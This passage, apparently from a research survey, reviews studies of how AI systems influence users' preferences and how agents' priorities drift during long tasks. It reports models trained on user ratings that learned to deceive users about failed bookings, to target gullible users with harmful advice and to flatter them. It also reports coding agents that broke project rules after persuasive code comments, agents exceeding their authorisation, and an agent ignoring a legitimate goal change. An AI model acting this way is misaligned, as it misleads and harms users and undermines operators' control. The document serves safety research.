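Because DPI treats returns as evidence, the agent's actions help determine the weights it infers. Suppose a first policy yields returns of (5, 1) and a second yields (1, 5). With β = 1, the inferred distribution over the gap d between the two hidden scores peaks at d = 8w(1 − w) for the first policy, where w is the weight on the first objective. This gives w = 0.79 for the first policy, compared with 0.21 for the second.

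| Policy followed | Inferred weights | Value of (5, 1) | Value of (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (0.79, 0.21) | 4.16 | 1.84 |
| (1, 5) | (0.21, 0.79) | 1.84 | 4.16 |

Under equal weights, both policies are worth 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. After it picks one, that policy looks more than twice as good as the other, so the choice is self-confirming, as in the three-policy example.

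An agent that follows (5, 1) with probability p will infer a first weight of 0.21 + 0.58p on average. The agent controls p, so it can influence the expected outcome, which makes the learning riggable.

This bias comes from the encoder's training and the rule for choosing among its eight draws, not from planning by the DPI agent's policy. When Cao and colleagues update the policy, they score all the estimated future returns with the weights the agent has at that step, so the policy gets no credit for reaching a state where the agent's weights would be easier to satisfy. If a designer instead scored each future reward with the weights the agent would have at that time, the policy would also learn to seek out such states.

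Weights can also shift without rigging. Armstrong and colleagues define reward functions over complete histories, so the logarithmic utility for energy and fairness counts as a single reward function, even though its local weights change as the agent uses energy. An agent that cares more about energy when its battery is low can therefore pass the test, but it fails if its actions also change how it values a complete history.

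The counterfactual remedy would make DPI uninfluenceable but wouldn't make its weights any better justified. If the agent inferred its weights from the returns of a default policy, a policy that earns (3, 3) would always lead it to weight both objectives equally, and one that earns (5, 1) would always lead it to give the first objective a weight of 0.79. The remedy works in the grid because the mother's answer is assumed to be correct, but a default policy's returns aren't assumed to indicate the correct weights.

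### People whose preferences change

Inferring a person's weights avoids this circularity only if the agent can't change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her a burger and forget what she said. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should obey, and it's even less obvious if the assistant spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied.

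Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions and one fixed reward function. In a DR-MDP, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can affect θ as well as the outside world:

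(s′, θ′) ~ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In their simplest example, Bob can be in one of two cognitive states. In his natural state, he dislikes conspiracy content and rates being shown it at −100. If the AI shows it to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates being shown it at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose an AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step. Showing him the content once gives a total of −100, twice gives 0, and three times gives +100. If the AI plans at least three steps ahead, it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way.

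Natural Bob's standards imply that the AI should never show him this content, even if he would enjoy it, whereas the conspiracy theorist's standards imply that it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Nothing in the numbers supports siding with natural Bob, though most people would. The same numbers could describe someone who hates their first piano lesson, loves the later ones, and loses interest whenever the lessons stop. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own stories, in which the influence can seem desirable. So an agent can't tell which preferences to trust just by looking at the rewards and how they change, and someone has to judge whether the change was legitimate.

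### Holding on to the original preferences

One natural response is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he then recovers by chance, the AI will lead him back to conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that asking again later may not help, because a person whose preferences are locked in may repeat them. A fixed prior anchor carries the same risk if its designer sets it at a bad moment.

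Judging outcomes by people's initial preferences doesn't even stop the AI from changing those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement. Once he becomes one, he comes to dislike the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it, although he now rates every step at −10.

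### How far ahead should the agent plan?

Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

A short planning horizon removes some of these incentives. An AI that plans one step ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten steps, and it has no reason to accept −100 from Bob now to get +100 later. Carroll and colleagues also considered cases with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is permanent and happens only if the AI causes it. They proved that an AI that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average long-run reward is higher after the change than the AI could achieve without it.

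But a short horizon can also leave out the harms of influence. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender system that optimizes only immediate engagement will choose clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon can take into account that clickbait reduces engagement overall. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No horizon is safe in general, because lengthening it to avoid clickbait can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile for the system.

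### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight possible objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so showing Bob the content pays even with a one-step horizon |
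| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, and can still change people, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural development, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their preferences to develop naturally | Rules out good influence too, and may leave the AI little to do |
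| Myopic reward | The person's now, about the next step only | Can favour clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Under ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), a policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that no other Pareto-dominates. This permits influence that all of the person's possible selves would welcome or at least accept. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

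Some of these objectives resemble those used in existing systems. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are closest to real-time reward, because users click on what they want at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human judgements is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Bui and Huynh scored BECON by the true weights at each step, which is also real-time reward. This was harmless in their simulations because the weights drifted at random, but with a real user, the same score would reward an agent for steering the user's priorities.

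The analysis assumes that the AI already knows every set of preferences a person could have and how each action would change them. Real systems would have to estimate all this, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect inference wouldn't settle whose judgement should count. Their examples are tiny, and prove that each objective can fail but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

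### Limiting how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that AI systems inevitably influence people's preferences and that this isn't always bad. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, but they wrongly claim that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's first stage, but it fails the second if another policy is better for one of a person's possible selves and worse for none. Their objection still applies when those selves disagree as sharply as Bob's.

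They propose that an AI should aim for the person's overall well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A limit called inner coherence caps the conflict between these layers over time:

Σ_t γ^t D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

D measures how much the layers disagree in the person's current situation, γ is a discount factor, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. If someone takes on extra work to support their family and the hours damage family life, D is high, and a good assistant might help them rethink the job. Another limit, reflective endorsement, caps how strongly the person, judging by their final preferences, would object to what happened.

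A fully converted Bob might satisfy both limits, because his wants and values agree and he is glad that the AI showed him the truth. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since the AI can change the person doing the judging. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and false beliefs, and their framework would have to rely mainly on these in Bob's case. They present the framework as a sketch and leave open how to measure conflict between layers.

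*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same issue about training AI on people's moral judgements, which can change over time. If someone's later answers reflect more careful thought, a developer should probably use them. If the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them, the developer may want to keep the earlier answers. Developers may not be able to tell which has happened from the answers alone, so they need to understand why people change their minds.

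### Language models trained on users' ratings

For language models, much of the evidence concerns ratings rather than lasting changes in what people value. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-tuned Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the results and started another.

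| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that users did it more often |
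| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed it too. Of the four settings, the advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot influences what the user does, which affects the user's later ratings. In the therapy setting, users already have the harmful wish, and in the booking setting they can't see what went wrong. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic.

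The model also learned whom to target. In a version of the therapy setting where only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, it gave those users harmful advice and treated the rest appropriately. It identified them from descriptions of their character, and still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned that they were gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

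The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. They first mixed in ordinary safety training, which had little effect on behaviour in the therapy setting even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made a harmful model look safer. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

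The agents in these experiments looked only one or two steps ahead. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly, so the experiments couldn't properly test whether longer planning leads to more manipulation. They also didn't involve real users.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained new versions of the chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

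The chatbot became more bubbly, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also began ending conversations unnecessarily, especially with the larger weight, using lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The results show that helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the new versions maintained them. Because they assigned users at random, the training almost certainly caused the rise in hearts. The test doesn't show whether the users were better off or whether their preferences changed.

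Adding an objective also reduces the share of the existing ones. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, the weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness's share falls from 70% to 54% even though its weight stays the same.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

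The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report testing each change separately, so it's hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

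Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

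OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This resembles the clickbait example, in which a system does well on each response but badly over a longer period.

The trial was a weak check on the training because both relied on users' approval. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well both in training and in a trial that measures whether users like it. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

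## Do language-model agents' own priorities drift during long tasks?

A language-model agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) has no explicit list of value weights that researchers can print out, as they can with the weights DPI or BECON infers. Its behaviour depends on a trained network, a system prompt containing standing instructions, and its context, the text of everything it has read and done so far. If the agent stops obeying an instruction to put efficiency before security, saying that its hidden weight on security has risen is an interpretation of its choices.

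The network normally stays the same during a task, so any drift within a session has to come from the context.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Some failures are unrelated to priorities. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents on weeks of replayed events, an agent assigned a daily digest worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks, as part of a wider tendency to do more than the task required.

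Agents can also lose an instruction during a long session, because the software around the model often replaces earlier text with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that these summaries drop standing rules, and that the resulting rise in violations was 8.3 times larger for ordinary company policies than for safety norms. Forgetting alone can therefore make an agent look as if it cares more about safety than about company policy. Keeping about 47 tokens (a few dozen words) of the rule in place brought violations back to zero.

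*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised when they repeat the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57% of runs. Across the models tested, agents that overstepped at least once on a task did so in about 83–86% of their runs of that task. That is too regular to be chance, but an agent that misread the same sentence every time would produce the same pattern without any change in its priorities.

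A better test is to reverse the instruction. An agent that breaks rules at random 10% of the time will break "efficiency over security" and "security over efficiency" equally often. If an agent breaks the first rule 60% of the time and the second 2% of the time, a preference for security is a more plausible explanation than random error, provided the two rules are equally clear and easy to follow.

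### Twelve requests and some persuasive comments

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, ran this test on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each run consisted of 12 coding requests in random order. A file of project rules, which the software copied into the system prompt, told the agent to favour one value over another. There were three pairs of values:

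- Utility and privacy: whether to send user records to a data pipeline raw or anonymised.
- Convenience and security: whether to write test-account passwords into the source code.
- Efficiency and security: whether to rely on an earlier login check or repeat it before each sensitive operation.

The researchers tested each pair in both directions, with and without comments in the code urging the agent to break the rule. Some comments were casual tips from a colleague, and others warned of legal action. The researchers ran each condition ten times per model, and a program checked the code after every request.

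| Rule favours | Comments favour | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Privacy | Nearly always breaks the rule | Drifts strongly | Some violations, none judged deliberate |
| Privacy | Utility | Almost no violations | Almost no violations | Deliberate violations |
| Convenience | Security | Violations rise over time | Violations rise over time | Violations rise even without comments |
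| Security | Convenience | Little drift | Little drift | Little drift |
| Efficiency | Security | 100% violations by step 9 | Few violations | Few violations |
| Security | Efficiency | Few violations | Few violations | Few violations |

GPT-5 mini's shift from efficiency to security is the clearest case. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked for signs that violations were deliberate, and the rate it found also rose from 0% at the start to 100% by step 9. Grok is the exception on privacy. Under pressure to preserve data for machine learning, it exported names and email addresses and told the user it was doing so "without anonymization".

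The convenience test provides limited evidence of drift because the program counted a violation whenever the required password was missing, so an agent that forgot to include it would score as favouring security. Forgetting may explain why GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the rule increasingly often even without comments, since Gemini didn't confirm that those violations were deliberate.

Forgetting explains the other two results less easily. GPT-5 mini could break the efficiency rule only by adding a login check. In the privacy test, every call to the pipeline had to set anonymisation to true or false, so an agent couldn't favour privacy by leaving something out.

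### Has the weight changed, or the evidence?

If outside auditors really have flagged raw user data as a critical problem, an agent that reads this in a comment also learns something about the consequences of obeying.

Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.7 on following instructions and 0.3 on security. Following the efficiency rule earns 1 point for obedience and loses h points for security, where h is the agent's estimate of the harm. Breaking the rule earns 0 on both. The weighted return from obeying is

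0.7 − 0.3h

If h starts at 0 and each comment raises it by 0.3, obeying is worth 0.07 after seven comments and −0.02 after eight. The agent obeys seven times and then stops, although its weights never change.

The experiments can't distinguish this from a real change in weights. One test would be to remove the comments halfway through, tell the agent they were false, and see whether it goes back to following the rule. A rise in violations over time doesn't settle the question, because by step 9 the context is longer and the agent has also read more comments.

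### A fund manager under pressure

An earlier experiment, reported in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), gave agents an overall goal instead of a coding rule. Four models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 quarters, the agent received news stories and emails favouring the other goal, but never a direct order to switch.

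The drift score is how far the share of the budget going to stocks that match the assigned goal falls below its level in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models drifted further from profit because of their own preferences or because the messages pushing them away from profit were more persuasive. Adding a sentence that told the agent to ignore the other goal greatly reduced drift in both directions.

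The researchers then required each agent to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and to cut emissions after that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new stocks.

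To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. This caused much less drift, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their context, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

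Imitation explains well why an agent keeps buying oil stocks after buying them for 30 quarters, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-5 mini's first security violations, because its context up to then showed a pattern of obedience. Imitation may have helped the violations spread once they started.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a more explicit prompt, all of these newer models stayed at or near zero drift over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

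In a further test, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 quarters, then a newer model received its context and took over for the next ten. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued an emissions goal for 32 quarters and was then supposed to switch to profit. Newer models took over ten quarters after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones.

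Ambiguous instructions may explain part of this. A prompt to "maximise profit" can leave it unclear whether the agent should sell what it already owns. When Menon and colleagues spelled this out in the takeover test, GPT-5 mini became consistently correct, while most other models improved slightly or not at all.

The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to prioritise the sickest. Most newer models kept to the rule under pressure, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes more easily than in the trading simulation. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

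GPT-5 mini ignored 30 quarters of messages about environmental harm in one design but gave in completely to comments about security in the other. A general tendency to give in to pressure can't explain both results. A stronger preference for security could explain them, but so could the different prompts, or the fact that a warning in a codebase looks more like a legitimate instruction than an investor's complaint does.

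### Stable preferences in long contexts

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences more directly. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving a model's weights from deletion. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some inconsistency:

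P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result to a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

In one test for drift, preference questions were placed inside long software-engineering logs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each ranked outcomes much as they did when the questions were asked alone, with strong correlations between the two sets of rankings. The test also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten checkpoints as more of the log appeared. For GPT-4o mini, the slopes were between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per checkpoint, the largest would add up to about 0.6 by the end, on a scale running roughly from −3 to 3. That change would be small but not negligible, and seven outcomes is a small sample.

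This doesn't contradict the drift experiments, because the logs contained no arguments for or against any of the outcomes. Stable preferences could even cause an agent to drift from its instructions. If a model's preference for security stays constant while its instructions influence it less, its behaviour will move towards security. One would expect this to produce the asymmetry that Saebo and colleagues found.

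Arguments can greatly change the views that models state. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. They also measured behaviour by looking at which actions or tools the models chose.

| Model | Stated views changed after debate | Behaviour changed after debate |
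|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

When one model tried to persuade another, the other's stated views changed early, while its behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Testing an agent only by asking about its values could therefore miss later changes in its behaviour.

Reading had smaller effects. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political answers after reading long texts, but its answers moved towards the texts' side by a net of only 7.2 percentage points for conservative texts and 1.4 for progressive ones. Many of the changes must have cancelled out, so some were probably noise. After doing its own web research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated answers.

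The models already disagreed with each other about the safety requests, so their positions on these were probably easier to shift than their firmest commitments. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the changes last.

### Real coding sessions and newer models

Ding, Yu and colleagues (*CONTEXTECHO*, 2026) used 57 long recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the work. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

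A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat may answer "Python" to the same question after a long session. Another model scored how much each answer sounded like a standard assistant, from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the score after one long real session differed by at least 0.3 from the score after meaningless text, and it was usually lower after the real session. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Summarising the context didn't reset it, and the average change over 169 summaries was −0.03.

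An early shift that then levels off differs from the gradual rise in GPT-5 mini's violations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports a similar early shift in simulated people with assigned values. Only 1.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the model, changed position after their first two conversations, but many had already moved away from their assigned values. One cultural category grew from 10.3% of the population to between 18.4% and 39.2%. Measuring drift from the first conversation onwards would miss most of that early shift.

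In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models. Claude Opus 5, released that July, shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. So newer models aren't uniformly more stable. The size of these shifts is uncertain because, in the 57-session study, the average shift was positive or negative depending on which model did the scoring.

A change in tone also doesn't necessarily mean a change in priorities. Ding and colleagues say they measure how a model responds, not an underlying personality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with earlier models. The experiments that set one value against another used models from 2025 or earlier, so the best evidence about changing priorities comes from older models than the best evidence about changing tone.

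### Notes to a future self

If drift depends on context, starting a new session should remove it. Many agents, though, write notes for later sessions.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised technical documents over 3,680 sessions. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly. In the rest, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. Afterwards, the agents answered a survey about politics and society.

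Repeated rejection made all three models slightly more critical of the system they worked in, by about 2% to 5% of the survey's seven-point scale. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, the agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. The notes usually described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. New agents that received notes from the repetitive job also expressed more critical views, even though their own work was easy.

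This is evidence that notes can carry a shift between sessions, but the follow-up was small and measured the agents' opinions, not whether they worked differently. The researchers also accept that the agents may have been playing the part of a frustrated worker, and some agents showed signs of knowing they were in a study. Other kinds of notes could plausibly carry shifts too. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that stored user preferences affected unrelated actions in all eight models tested.

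Deleting the notes should undo the change, since the network itself hasn't changed. That makes this kind of drift easier to reverse than a change caused by further training, but only if somebody knows which notes caused it.

### When should an agent break its instructions?

A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its instructions, not whether those instructions were good. In the emergency-room simulation, critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that moved them ahead of insured patients with minor injuries would get a bad score, yet many people would say its trained values were working as they should, like a fixed prior anchor.

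The opposite failure can be just as serious. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases of agent failure as drift that built up over repeated interactions. In one of these 56, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers talked it into setting prices to zero and giving away stock until the business went broke. Nobody responsible for the business would have accepted this change as a correction. The case therefore fits the definition of value drift if the agent's priorities really changed, but the agent may simply have been gullible.

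GPT-5 mini's turn towards security is harder to classify. It obeyed the efficiency rule at first and changed after reading more comments. If its trained values were enough to reject the rule, one would expect it to object at the first request, when the rule was just as risky. Whether the change was reasonable depends on whether it should have believed the comments. Anyone who can edit the code can add one, and Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate orders.

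Context can also make agents' code less secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that all five agents tested copied insecure patterns from existing code, and that in 69.9% of reviews they then identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced. Telling them to follow the project's conventions made the copying worse. Instructions can also override trained values. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. A test that counts only broken instructions would score this compliance as good behaviour.

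An agent whose priorities never drift can still fail by ignoring a legitimate change to its goal. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

An agent that doubts an instruction can also stop and ask. Saebo and colleagues counted a refusal as neither obedience nor a violation, so their violations are cases where the agent wrote code that broke the rule. Even if the agent was right about the risk, the project's owners could have overruled it only if they noticed the change in the code.

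## What goes wrong when an assistant tracks a user's changing preferences?

A coding agent can read its project's rules, but a personal assistant often has to infer what its user wants from months of conversation. Its estimate can be wrong even if the assistant's own priorities never drift. It may keep using a preference the user has outgrown, apply one where it doesn't belong, treat a passing remark as a lasting change, or accept a preference that someone else planted. Correcting one of these errors can make another more likely. An assistant that updates quickly rarely keeps using old preferences, but it more often mistakes a joke for a real preference.

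### Outdated preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks without saying so. If she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the assistant answers with more questions, it has correctly remembered her old preference but missed that it changed.

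To test language models on such cases, Li and colleagues used a program to set what each of 360 simulated users wanted over six months and which life events changed those preferences. Language models then wrote matching conversations, about 4,300 turns per user, in which the user mentions each life event without stating the new preference. Each of the 4,245 test questions offers five replies, one of which fits the user's current preference. If that preference has changed, another reply fits the old one.

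Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. This filter removes questions where the right reply looks best even without the history, and leaves many where a wrong reply does. When they relaxed the filter to three models out of five, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to performance in ordinary use, and comparisons within the test are more informative.

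All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they chose a wrong reply, they picked the outdated one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from evenly spread errors. That is about four extra outdated replies per hundred errors, so most failures have some other cause, such as not finding a preference or not applying it.

A smaller test with newer models gives stronger evidence that they fail to notice when preferences change. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and trimmed each conversation history to the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, against 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, against 63.5%, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and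 Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong.

People can usually infer how a life event has changed someone's preference. Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the conversation about the event, and at least two of them picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Some of the intended answers are debatable, though. In one case, a restaurant owner asks for stories and imagery after a breakup, and later events change her preferred style to step-by-step plans. She then asks for a "confidence jolt" the night before a radio debate. A three-step plan counts as correct and a list of quick tips counts as wrong, but a real person might be happy with either.

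### How often do life events change preferences?

To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a planned experience and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this change may be noise, since people don't always rate the same thing consistently.

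An assistant that revised its picture of the user after every life event would therefore usually be wrong. If it starts from a 17.5% chance that the user's preferences have changed, a change becomes more likely than not only when further evidence is at least 4.7 times as probable if they have changed as if they haven't.

In many of the simulated histories, the user shows the new preference again in later conversations, but the models made poor use of this further evidence. In histories written by one of the three generating models, average accuracy was 20.8% when the new preference appeared more often than the old one, and 34.4% when the old one appeared more often.

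Memory software didn't help either. Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages instead of reading all of it, and searching this way lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. A conversation about a promotion contains nothing about how to answer philosophical questions, so a search for similar text tends to miss it. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. Taking notes lost information too. When the two newer models wrote notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, although they had been instructed to record changed preferences.

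### When the assistant has to act

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that carry out requests such as ordering food or booking a trip. Each of 56 simulated users makes a series of requests, and the agents have 66 tools. Between requests, the agent sees new conversations and records of what the user browsed, bought and reviewed. Some of these show that a preference has appeared, disappeared or changed, while others are irrelevant or misleading.

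Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 50.3% of attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of tasks. Its average success rate fell to 45.4% when it maintained its own memory and to 43.0% when it searched stored records. Across models, scores tended to fall as a user's requests accumulated.

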